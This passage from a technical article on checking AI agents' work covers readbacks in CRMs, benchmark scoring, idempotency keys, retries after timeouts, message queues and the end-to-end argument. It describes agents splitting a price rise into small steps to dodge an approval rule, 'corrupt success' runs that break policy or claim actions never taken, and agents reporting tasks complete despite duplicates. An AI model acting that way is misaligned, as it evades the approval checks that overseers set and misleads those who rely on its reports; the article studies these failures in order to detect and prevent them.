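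The checker can do better by reading from the main database, if the CRM allows it, or by using the row's version. All Things Distributed describes programs that discard any read whose version is older than the last version they read. A checker can do the same if it learns which version the update produced. For D-4417, it would discard version 7 and read again until it got version 8 or later. It should take the update's version number from the CRM's response, as recorded by the software that passes the agent's calls to the CRM, and not from the agent's report.

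Stale reads can also make a bad result look good. If the copy is behind, the checker may read the old amount and report a failure that didn't happen. It may also read the correct D-4417 before the duplicate D-4502 has arrived, and pass the task. Checking the version of D-4417 doesn't catch this, because the duplicate is a different row. To check that something did *not* happen, the checker has to wait until the window has closed.

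### Choosing a wait and a deadline

The length of the wait should come from measurement. A company can make a few thousand test updates and time how long each takes to appear where the checker reads. Let s(t) be the share that have still not appeared after t seconds, and let f be the share of tasks in which the agent never made the update. If the checker sees the old values after t seconds, either the copy is behind or the agent didn't write. The probability that the copy is behind is

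P(copy behind | old values) = (1 − f) s(t) / [(1 − f) s(t) + f].

Suppose that 1% of updates are still missing after 2 seconds and 0.1% after 8 seconds, and that the agent fails to write in 5% of tasks. Then 16% of alarms at 2 seconds would be false (0.0095 / 0.0595), compared with just under 2% at 8 seconds. The proportion of false alarms rises as the agent becomes more reliable. If the agent failed to write in only 0.5% of tasks, about two-thirds of the alarms at 2 seconds would be false.

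The checker can read the row after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and treat an early match as provisional. The last read confirms the match, and the delay allows time for duplicates and changes made by automatic rules to appear. If some of the company's rules run only once an hour, the checker should either delay the final read until they have run or note in the verdict that they aren't covered.

The deadline also depends on what happens next. If the manager will open the deal tomorrow morning, an hour's delay does no harm. If the new stage makes another program send Harlow Dental a contract, the verdict has to arrive before that program runs, or the program has to wait for it. The AgentSkeptic readme on Pkg Stats recommends making the program wait. A developer puts the check just before a step that nobody can undo, such as billing a customer, and the step doesn't run if the check fails.

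If the CRM's response gave version 8 but the copy still shows version 7 when the deadline passes, the verdict is "unknown". If the main database shows version 7 and the old values, the postcondition does not hold.

### All-or-nothing scoring in CRM-Agent-Bench

Salesforce's benchmark tests agents on this kind of work. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, described an early version, then spelled CRMAgentBench, in August 2026. The version that Banerjee and colleagues released in October has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, payments and travel. Each task comes with its own list of checks. They can cover the tools the agent must call, the values it must pass to them, the order of the calls, what it tells the customer, what the database should contain afterwards, and what the agent must not do or change. Each check cᵢ scores 1 or 0, and the score for a run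 is their product:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

One failed check makes the whole score 0, so a polite and accurate reply can't make up for a missing payment. One marketing task leaves out a campaign's ID so that the agent has to look it up. The scoring program already has the correct ID and compares it with the one the agent used. The same principle applies to fetching D-4417 by the manager's identifier.

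The sixteen systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second at 82.7%. For four of the systems, they also calculated the score from the reply alone, which was 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher. Because 153 tasks have no check on the reply and passed automatically at that stage, this difference only approximates the share of failures that a reader of the replies would miss.

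Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the database, and only 45 check that particular data stayed the same. Most of the others rely on a record that the agent made the right tool calls and that those calls succeeded. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a successful call reliably changes the data. In a live CRM, the dropped field and the overwritten stage could both happen after a successful call.

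In August, Banerjee reported that even the strongest model fell from 96% on easy tasks to 66% on hard ones. The drop was much smaller in the October results, where Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 88.4% of the easy tasks and 79.7% of the hard ones, and only the weakest systems lost more than 20 points. The August and October figures come from different releases and probably different models, so they don't show that agents improved on hard tasks in two months.

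Both publications also measure how consistently an agent succeeds. The measure, *pass^k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time,

pass^k = pᵏ, so at p = 0.9 and k = 10, pass^10 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An agent that gets an update right nine times out of ten has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. If reading the row back after each update catches 95% of failures, the agent still fails just as often, but the chance of at least one undetected failure in ten updates falls from 65% to about 5%.

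This formula should not be applied to a benchmark's average score. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds, so the formula gives 0.855³, or about 63%, as the share of tasks passed in all three. The actual share was 78.2%. The average hides large differences between tasks, because the agent nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. A company can therefore find the kinds of task that usually fail and give them to a person. Some failures do not repeat, however. The same model passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks had a different outcome from one round to the next.

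### The right row by a forbidden route

An agent can evade the rule that an increase of more than 20% needs approval by splitting the increase into smaller steps. For example, it could raise the amount from £15,000 to £16,800 (12%), and then to £18,500 (10%). Neither step triggers the rule. D-4417 would end up in Negotiation at £18,500, no other deal would have changed, and every check described so far would pass, even though the total increase of 23% required approval.

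Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for this kind of result on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They call it *corrupt success*: the run passes the benchmark, but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer along the way. It is distinct from the false successes that Advani counted, all of which were failed runs. Cao and colleagues tested three models on the airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task:

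| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. On retail tasks, Mistral had a higher ordinary score than Kimi, but a lower score once the corrupt runs were excluded.

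These numbers depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which read the full transcript of each run, the company policy and the correct solution, and looked for six kinds of violation. Language models did badly as judges in Advani's tests, so the human checks matter. Cao and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 150 of GPT-5's judgements and confirmed 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had classed as corrupt, and agreed with it in about 94% of cases.

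That is reasonable support for the violations GPT-5 flagged, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed. Any missed violations would make the true figures higher. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test and had the fewest violations, so it may have been biased towards its own work. The published checks covered the flagged runs, so they would not have revealed such a bias.

A larger qualification is that only one of the six kinds of violation is an action the policy forbids. The others include misstating a policy, inventing a detail such as a price, and claiming an action the agent never took. In the airline runs, forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. The published percentages imply that at most about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's involved a forbidden action. These rates are still high for a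 company whose agents issue refunds, but they are far below the headline range.

Some of the corrupt runs passed by accident. In a few, the simulated customer confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn to make it.

To catch the two-step increase, the checker has to read the deal's change history as well as its current row. The history would show two increases from the agent's account a few seconds apart. Some actions don't change any row, such as looking up another customer's details. To catch those, the checker needs a log of tool calls from the software that carries them out. Banerjee and colleagues use such a log to check for calls to forbidden tools, and they fail a run even if the tool rejected the call.

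The sixteen systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs on tasks that had any, but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B respected the prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of its runs, yet ranked fourteenth overall. An agent can avoid a forbidden action by recognising it as forbidden or by failing before it reaches that step, and the log looks the same in both cases.

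## Checking before a retry when the response is lost

A readback can also help before the agent writes its report, when it has to decide whether to repeat a request. Suppose an agent setting up a new customer calls a mail tool to send exactly one welcome message. The mail service sends the message, but the network loses the reply and the agent gets a timeout. It would have got the same timeout if the request had never reached the mail service. The agent should send the message again only if the first one didn't go out, because otherwise the customer gets two.

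### Two histories, one timeout

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the problem formally. Let h be the history in which the service sent the message and h′ the history in which it didn't. The tool interface turns each history into an observation, Γ(h) or Γ(h′), which is everything the agent can see. Let A(h) be the set of next actions that are safe after h. The agent has no reliable way to continue if

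Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The first condition means both histories look the same to the agent. The second means no action is safe in both. For the welcome message, the safe action is to do nothing after h and to resend after h′.

Better reasoning can't solve this because the model's input is the same whether or not the message went out. Asking the agent again can't settle whether a refund went through for the same reason. Let p be the probability that the model resends after this timeout. The customer gets a duplicate with probability p if the message went out, and gets nothing with probability 1 − p if it didn't. These two error rates add up to 1, so a model that is more cautious about resending sends fewer duplicates but leaves more customers without a message.

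The second condition depends on what counts as safe. Telling a person that the outcome is unknown is safe in both histories, and Wang accepts this when scoring tasks whose policy calls for it. The impossibility therefore applies to an agent that has to finish the task by itself.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents can tell if a timed-out request took effect. The benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, mail and ticketing, and keeps a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. Some pairs of runs were identical except that the timed-out request had taken effect in only one. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs in which both runs had the same situation, so the hidden difference had no visible influence on what the agents did.

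### Revealing the state or making the repeat harmless

Wang describes two solutions. One is to give the agent evidence that differs between the histories, for example by having it read the mail service's Sent folder. The other is to change the tool so that one action is safe in both histories, even though the agent never learns which is real.

An idempotency key does the latter. The agent's software generates an identifier and attaches it to the request. If the server receives a second request with the same key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Resending the welcome message with its original key therefore sends the message if the first request never arrived, and doesn't send a second one if it did.

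A version-conditional write has a similar effect for changes to a record. The agent asks the CRM to set deal D-4417 to £18,500 only if the row is still at version 7. If the first request got through, the row is at version 8 and the CRM rejects the repeat. This also works if the first request is delayed, because the repeat moves the row to version 8 and the CRM then rejects the original. The method doesn't suit a welcome message, which has no earlier version to compare.

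Keys have limits that depend on the service. The payment company Stripe explains its rules in a documentation page, *Idempotent requests*. In version 1 of its interface, Stripe saves the first response and returns it to every repeat, even if that response was a 500 server error. In version 2, it tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response. Stripe may delete version 1 keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. An agent that resumes a stalled task two days later could therefore charge a customer twice, even with the right key. Stripe also returns an error if the repeat's parameters differ from the original's, which can easily happen when a language model rewrites the request and rewords a description.

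Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard header for carrying keys in web requests. Pan (2026), in *Agent-First Tool API*, describes a framework that makes keys compulsory for every tool that changes data and computes them from chosen input fields. If the same key arrives again within a set window (24 hours by default), the tool returns the saved result, so a repeated request to create a ticket doesn't create a second one. But if the key covers only the customer and the amount, and a customer buys the same £10 item twice in a day, the framework will treat the second charge as a repeat.

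### Verify-before-retry on one welcome message

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined a readback with a key. They built a wrapper, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, and called the method *verify-before-retry*. For the welcome message it works like this:

1. The wrapper computes a key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the content of the message and a rounded time. It sends the request with this key.
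2. It reads the tool response. If the response is "success" or a definite failure, the wrapper passes that result to the agent and stops. A timeout is neither, so it continues.
3. It waits briefly, then reads the mail service's records and tests the postcondition.
4. If the message is there, it returns "success" without resending. If the message is absent, it resends the request with the same key. If the read is inconclusive, it goes back to step 2.
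5. When it has used up its permitted rounds, it returns "failure".

If the service sent the message and its records show it, the customer gets one message. The customer also gets one message if the request never arrived, because the wrapper finds no record and resends. If the service sent the message but its records are out of date, the wrapper resends by mistake. Then only the key can prevent a duplicate, provided the mail service honours it.

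The published steps have a flaw at the end. Mansoor and colleagues allowed one retry per action in their experiments. Read literally with that limit, the steps return "failure" after resending without reading the second response. They also return "failure" after a single inconclusive read. The code that ran the experiments may handle these cases differently, but if a developer copied the steps, an agent would receive "failure" when the outcome was unknown and might well try again.

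Repeating the call may still send a duplicate message, even with the key. If the model words the repeated call slightly differently, or if the clock has moved into the next interval, the wrapper computes a new key and the mail service treats the repeat as a new message. The key includes the rounded time so that a genuine second message next week gets a new key.

### Results in the simulator

Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent that retried immediately, using two tasks in a simulator. One was the customer set-up described above. In the other, the agent had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. At the high fault level, the simulator had a 35% chance of timing out after the request had gone out, a 25% chance of temporarily hiding a completed change, a 15% chance of completing only part of an action and a 10% chance of a conflict with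 another change. The medium and low levels used smaller probabilities. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, making 300 in total, all with Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite model.

| Task | Faults | Duplicates: immediate retry | Duplicates: wrapper | Task success: immediate retry | Task success: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer set-up | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
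| Customer set-up | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer set-up | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

At the high fault level, the number of customer set-up runs with a duplicate fell from 18 of 25 to 5 of 25, and the invoice result was almost the same. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes the reduction as significant in every setting, but its p-values for customer set-up are 0.050 at the low level and 0.062 at the medium level, neither of which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

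The comparison also makes the wrapper look better than it should, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore measures the harm from behavior it imposed on the model. Current models mostly don't behave this way. In LIMBO, the six strongest of the nine models that Li tested usually checked before retrying, and they produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs in which the service acted but its reply was lost.

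Li also put a version of verify-before-retry around four models and measured how often they completed the task without duplicates under a range of faults. The rate rose only for the weakest model, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, from 59% to 62%. It fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Every instruction in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which helped these models avoid duplicates. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a readback can resolve. Most of the increase came from the weaker models. Many client libraries also retry requests automatically, which can cause duplicates without the company noticing, even when the model is careful. When Li added this kind of retry, the share of runs completed without duplicates fell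 from 72% to 50%, because the software had already repeated the request by the time the model saw anything.

### What the wrapper misses

The wrapper runs its readback only after an ambiguous response and accepts "success" without checking it. But Mansoor and colleagues point out that a service can return "200 OK" after completing only part of an action. Suppose the accounting system creates the invoice row, fails to fill in the amount and returns "200 OK". Their postcondition for the invoice requires the row to exist with the right invoice number and amount, so testing it would catch the error, but the wrapper stops at step 2 without doing so. Running the readback after every response would fix this, but would add one more read per action.

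An agent also needs to check before retrying when it gets an error that looks definite. In one LIMBO run, the mail service sent an email and then returned a 500 error. GPT-5.4 mini immediately sent the email again without checking the Sent folder, and reported the task as completed. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 8% of runs with a misleading 500 error, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash combined.

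Task success for customer set-up is another problem. The wrapper scored 100% at the high fault level, even though 20% of those runs contained a duplicate and the task called for exactly one welcome message. The published postcondition explains how this could happen. It requires the customer's status to be active and the activation time to be filled in, but doesn't mention the message at all, so it would hold with two messages or none. A better version would be:

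C(S′) is true if and only if the customer's status is "active", the activation time is not empty, and the mail service's records contain exactly one welcome message to this customer.

Mansoor and colleagues also ran a separate test on customer set-up at the medium fault level, to see which part of the method mattered:

| Method | Task success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry immediately | 58% | 42% |
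| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is absent | 72% | 28% |

Checking without retrying did slightly better than the full method. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry is another chance for a duplicate or a new fault. The gap is eight points and could be chance if this test had a few dozen runs per method, as the main one did. The simulator also favours not retrying, because its timeouts occur after the service has started or finished the action. In a system where many timed-out requests never reach the service, an agent that never retries would leave many customers without a message.

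In each row of this second table, the success and duplicate rates add up to 100%. A duplicate seems to have counted as a failure in this test but not in the main one, so the two sets of success rates measure different things.

### Requests still in flight

An accurate readback can still lead to a duplicate if the original request takes effect later. In another LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request timed out, so the agent listed the latest posts and then published the announcement again. The original request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, which left two announcements. The agent reported the task as completed.

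The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs with a delayed request like this one, compared with 0.5% when the service had already acted. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem by itself. Compare a world in which the original request never takes effect with one in which it takes effect after a delay δ. Suppose that in the first world the agent always completes the task within a time T. It can do so only by resending, so it must resend by then. Let λ be the time a new post takes to show up in a read. If

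δ > T + λ,

everything the agent has seen up to that moment is the same in both worlds. It therefore resends in the second world too, and when the original arrives there are two posts.

The proof does not rule out waiting if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every delayed request in LIMBO took 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking completed 99% of runs without a duplicate, while one that waited 60 seconds completed only 43%. When Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the completion rate only to 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When keys were available on every write and the wrapper attached them, the rate was 94% and the average run took a minute and a half.

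*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the original key still protects the request, or if evidence shows that the original attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A "not found" result from an ordinary search isn't enough evidence, because the request may still be running or the search may be out of date. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that an expired key doesn't justify a retry, and treats "unresolved" as a legitimate outcome when the service offers no better evidence. Some services provide such evidence through a durable task handle, an identifier the agent can use later to check what happened to a particular request.

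Having a way to check can even make duplicates more common. Among the strongest models in LIMBO, the duplicate rate after a fault was 28% when the agent could read current data and 31% when the reads lagged, but 13% when it had no way to check. Agents that couldn't check asked the simulated human operator for help in 87% of runs, while those that could check relied on a read that couldn't show a request still in progress.

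### Who should choose the key

Agents generally use keys when a tool accepts them. When Li made keys available on every write, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases, an agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, one of them by adding "-retry1" to the old key, and both caused duplicates.

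Liu and colleagues found that a model can also choose the wrong key because of how that key is labelled. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, that a request had timed out, gave it the original key and explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate. They also showed it a second, invalid key. When they labelled the second key "Alternative key string", Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 cases. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original key in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19.

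Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't indicate how often agents make this mistake at work. But it supports Li's suggestion that the surrounding software should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

### Correcting the final claim

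The agent's report rarely reveals a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no actions with uncertain outcomes, although the reporting tool had a field for them. Reading back the final state is therefore useful even when the agent isn't deciding whether to retry.

Wang's AFT-Bench ("agent-first tooling") measures how much such a check improves the agent's final claim. It compares pairs of runs that have the same task, starting state, fault and model and differ only in what the tool interface offers. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the tool reported success when the postcondition did not hold, or failure when it did, which is the case that Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper skips. Across 144 pairs, giving the agent a way to verify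 the outcome reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5).

The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that average doesn't describe any of the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol could also use the evidence, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid the incorrect claims. Such caution only partly replaces a readback. An agent that writes "I could not confirm that the message went out" has made no false claim, but somebody still has to find out whether the customer received the message.

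The benefit was larger when an action had several parts and the tool response overstated how many were complete. Verification raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points, a net gain of 14 pairs out of 27. With so few pairs, the confidence interval is wide, from 25.9 to 77.8 points.

AFT-Bench also tested the other remedy, making repeats harmless. When the service completed an action but the reply was lost, tools with protections such as idempotency keys reduced duplicates by 56.9 points across 72 pairs. Conditional writes and similar safeguards reduced unsafe changes by 50 points in runs where the record or the agent's permissions had changed since the agent last looked. Wang repeated these tests with a persistent SQLite database instead of the in-memory simulator. The weaker tools produced nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.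 Wang deliberately triggered the relevant fault in these tests, so the figures measure how much each remedy helps when the fault occurs, not how many errors it would prevent in ordinary use.

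## Queue records and processing status

A request can take effect long after the agent makes it, because many services put a description of the job in a *message queue*, reply that they have accepted it, and leave a separate program, called a *worker*, to do it later. A queue lets a shop accept a thousand refund requests in a minute even if its workers can handle only a hundred, and the waiting requests aren't lost if a worker crashes. But the tool call ends before the work begins, so even an accurate tool response can't show whether the customer got the money.

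### A refund and an email, stage by stage

Suppose an agent asks a shop's refund service to return £80 to a customer and its mail service to send a confirmation. Each job passes through several systems, most of which write a record.

| Stage | Refund: record and writer | Email: record and writer | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Tool call, in the log of the software that runs the agent's tools | The same log | The agent made this call with these values | The request never arrives |
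| Accepted | "202 Accepted", from the refund service | "202 Accepted", from the mail service | The service received the request and didn't reject it outright | A later check rejects it |
| Queued | Queue entry, from the queue software | Queue entry, from the queue software | The job is waiting | No worker is running, or the entry expires |
| Taken by a worker | "In progress" mark, from the queue software | "In progress" mark, from the queue software | A worker received the job | The worker crashes, before or after acting |
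| Processed | "Pending" refund, from the payment company | "250" reply, from the recipient's mail server | Another organisation has taken over the job | The bank refuses the refund, or the message bounces |
| Settled or delivered | "Succeeded", from the payment company | Message in the mailbox, from the recipient's mail system | The last system that keeps a record has finished | The bank returns the money, or the message sits in a spam folder |
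| Reversed | "Failed" or "returned", from the payment company | None, since a sender can't reliably take back a delivered email | The earlier "succeeded" no longer describes the outcome | Nobody notices the change |

An agent that has seen only "202 Accepted" can truthfully write that it has requested the refund. The confirmation email, however, may reach the customer while the refund is still in the queue. The shop can prevent this by sending the email only when the payment company's record changes to "succeeded".

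### What "accepted" means on the web

RFC 9110, the standard for HTTP requests and responses, has separate status codes for finished and unfinished work (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). A 200 response means the request has succeeded (*2xx Successful*). A 202 response means the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it, and the request "might or might not eventually be acted upon" (*202 Accepted*). This response is "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work ends, so the server ought to point to a status monitor, where the client can look up the job's progress.

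RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes the previous version of the standard on how a server should answer a deletion request. It should send 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and 204 if it has happened and the server has nothing to add. If a customer asks a shop to erase her data and the agent gets a 202, the data is probably still there.

An agent may never see whether a service completed a request or only accepted it. Many programs check only whether a response code is between 200 and 299, and a tool written this way will report 202 (Accepted) to the model as "success". Some services also return 200 for work they have only queued. Developers therefore have to find out what each service's responses mean and make sure the agent is told when a request has been accepted but not yet completed.

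### What "250" means for email

Mail servers pass messages to each other using a protocol called SMTP. The sending server transmits the message after a `DATA` command, and the receiving server answers with a code. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) specifies that code 250, sent after the message data, means the receiving server accepts responsibility for the message. That server must then deliver the message, keep trying if the problem is temporary, or notify the sender if delivery fails. The code's standard text, "Requested mail action okay, completed", can therefore appear before the message has been delivered.

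Klensin recommends that a mail server generally wait at least 30 minutes between delivery attempts, and says it usually needs to keep trying for at least four to five days. A server could therefore accept a message with a 250 reply on Monday morning and give up on delivering it on Friday.

The failure notice, or bounce, goes to the message's return address. If the shop's agent sends from an address that nobody reads, the shop will miss the bounce and still believe that the customer has the message. If the return address is empty, the server must not send a notice. Servers may also drop suspicious mail without telling the sender. Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous" but acknowledges that the standard permits it. Five days without a bounce therefore don't prove delivery either.

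One reply can also cover several outcomes. If a message has three recipients and the server finds it can deliver to only two, it must still reply "OK" to the message data and report the failed delivery to the third recipient in a later notice.

The sender's own mailbox adds little evidence of delivery. A remote server may still reject a message later, even if it appears among the sent items, as the news site Libnanews points out in an article on checking agents' work.

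An agent can deliver a message and still fail the task. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a study for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed models on twelve office, customer-service and personal tasks. In one run, an agent told a new employee by email that the staff handbook was attached, but its call to the email tool included no attachment. In a few other runs, agents guessed an address instead of looking it up, and wrote to `angsana.com` when the company used `angsanacapital.com`. If somebody else owns the guessed domain, its server may well accept the message and return 250. A checker has to compare the address and attachments with what the task required, using the company's own staff records.

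### "Processing", "succeeded" and reversed

Payment companies use different names for refund statuses. A refund typically starts as "pending" or "processing", which means the payment company has the request, and ends as "succeeded" or "failed".

A payment company may mark a refund "succeeded" once it has sent the money to the card network or bank, but the bank may take several more days to credit the customer's account. If the customer has closed the account, the bank may send the money back, and the payment company will then change the status or add an entry for the returned payment. Payments to the shop can also be reversed, because a customer can dispute a card payment weeks after it succeeded.

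The postcondition C therefore has to be checked against the state of the payment system at a specific time t, written S_t. C(S_t) may be true on Tuesday and false on Friday, even though the agent did nothing wrong and Tuesday's check was accurate. The checker can record "settled as of Tuesday, 14:00" and reopen the case if the payment company reports a return. An agent that looks up the refund on Friday should read the payment company's record again rather than rely on Tuesday's result.

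### Redelivery and dead letters

When a worker takes a job, the queue software usually hides the entry from other workers and deletes it only after the worker finishes the job and sends an acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement arrives within a set time, the entry becomes visible again and another worker takes it. Engineers call this *at-least-once delivery*.

A crash can cause a job to run twice. Suppose a worker asks the payment company for an £80 refund but crashes before acknowledging the job. A second worker then picks up the same entry and asks for the refund again. The customer gets £160 unless both workers send the same idempotency key. The agent's transcript shows nothing wrong because the agent made only one request.

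Acknowledging a job before doing it avoids repeating the job, but the job may then never be done. If the worker acknowledges the job and crashes before contacting the payment company, the queue software has already deleted the entry, so no worker will try again.

Some jobs fail every time, perhaps because the order number contains a typo. To stop workers from retrying these forever, developers set a maximum number of attempts, after which the queue software moves the entry to a separate *dead-letter queue*. Workers don't normally read this queue, so entries stay there until a person or another program deals with them or they expire.

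### Why an empty queue isn't enough

An agent may look at the refund queue, find no entries and report that the workers have processed all the refunds. The queue would also be empty if the jobs had never entered it, had expired or had moved to the dead-letter queue, or if workers had acknowledged them and then crashed. It can look empty while workers are still busy, because some monitoring pages count only entries that no worker has taken. Gemini CLI drew a similar conclusion when it found the old folder empty.

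Counting at both ends is a better check:

missing = requested − (at the payment company + waiting + in progress + dead-lettered).

Suppose agents requested 200 refunds yesterday. This morning the payment company lists 193 refunds, no jobs are waiting or in progress, and the dead-letter queue holds 4 jobs. Three refunds are missing (200 − (193 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 3), although the main queue is empty.

The total can also hide faults that cancel out. If 2 of the 193 refunds are for the same request, the payment company has handled only 192 requests and 4 are missing. The checker should therefore match the refunds to the requests one by one, using an identifier that passes through every stage.

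### The transactional outbox

Jobs can also go missing before they reach the queue. When the shop approves a refund, its software has to change the order's row in the database and put a job in the queue, which is a separate system. If the software changes the row first and then crashes, the order shows a refund on the way, but no worker will issue it. If it adds the job first and then crashes, the customer gets the money, but the order shows no refund.

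The *transactional outbox* closes this gap. The software writes the outgoing job to a table in the same database as the order, within one transaction, which means that the database saves both changes or neither:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET refund_status = 'requested' WHERE id = 'A-311';
INSERT INTO outbox (order_id, action, amount)
  VALUES ('A-311', 'refund', 80.00);
COMMIT;
```

A separate program, the relay, reads new rows in the outbox, adds each job to the queue and marks the row as sent. If the relay crashes before sending a job, the row is still there when it restarts. If it crashes after sending the job but before marking the row, it will send the job again, so the workers still need protection against processing the same job twice.

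The outbox lets a checker rule out the possibility that an order was marked "requested" but no job for it was ever saved in the database. An outbox row marked "sent" shows only that the job entered the queue. If the transaction had set the order's status to "refunded" instead, every program that reads the order would see a completed refund before any worker had started.

### The end-to-end argument

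*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the classic explanation of why a chain of successful stages doesn't prove that the whole job succeeded. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, splits it into packets and sends them across a network. Software on B reassembles the file and writes it to B's disk.

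The network might lose, change or duplicate a packet. A's disk might also return bad data, software on either computer might make a mistake while copying, memory might fail briefly, or one of the machines might crash halfway. Making every stage reliable would require every program involved to be correct, including those that somebody else wrote.

Saltzer and colleagues recommend one check at the end. A *checksum* is a short value calculated from a file's contents, which is very likely to change if the contents change. The original file f has a stored checksum c(f). After the transfer, B reads its copy f′ back from the disk, calculates c(f′) and sends the value to A. The program declares the transfer complete only if

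c(f′) = c(f).

If the values differ, the transfer starts again. B has to read the file from its disk rather than reuse the data it received from the network, because the final write may have failed. This is a readback as defined here, with the file on B's disk as the truth source.

Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the threats, so the program would still need the final check. Saltzer and colleagues describe what happened at MIT when programmers assumed they didn't need it. The network verified a checksum each time a packet travelled between gateways, the computers that connected the local networks, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes, and the checksums didn't detect the errors because they happened between checks. Some of an operating system's source files were damaged,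 and their owners had to correct them by hand against old printouts.

A refund can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the queue entry contains the number 80, meaning pounds, and the worker passes it to a payment company that counts in pence. The refund service accepts a valid request, the queue delivers it unchanged, the worker finishes without an error and the payment company refunds 80 pence as instructed, so every stage accurately records success. Only comparing the final refund with the £80 in the original task reveals the error.

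Acknowledgements have the same limitation. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message to another computer. Application programmers found this of little use, because they wanted to know whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only the application on that computer could report whether it had. A receipt signed by the payment company is a stronger version of such a report.

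### Finding the end

Saltzer and colleagues warn that the end points depend on the application and that identifying them takes care. In a live phone call, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so the network shouldn't delay the call to recover every packet. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than avoiding delay.

Whether a delivered email completes an agent's task also depends on the task. If a shop has to notify customers of a price change, a copy in the customer's mailbox may be enough. But a request for consent isn't complete until the customer answers, so proof of delivery doesn't show that the agent finished the task.

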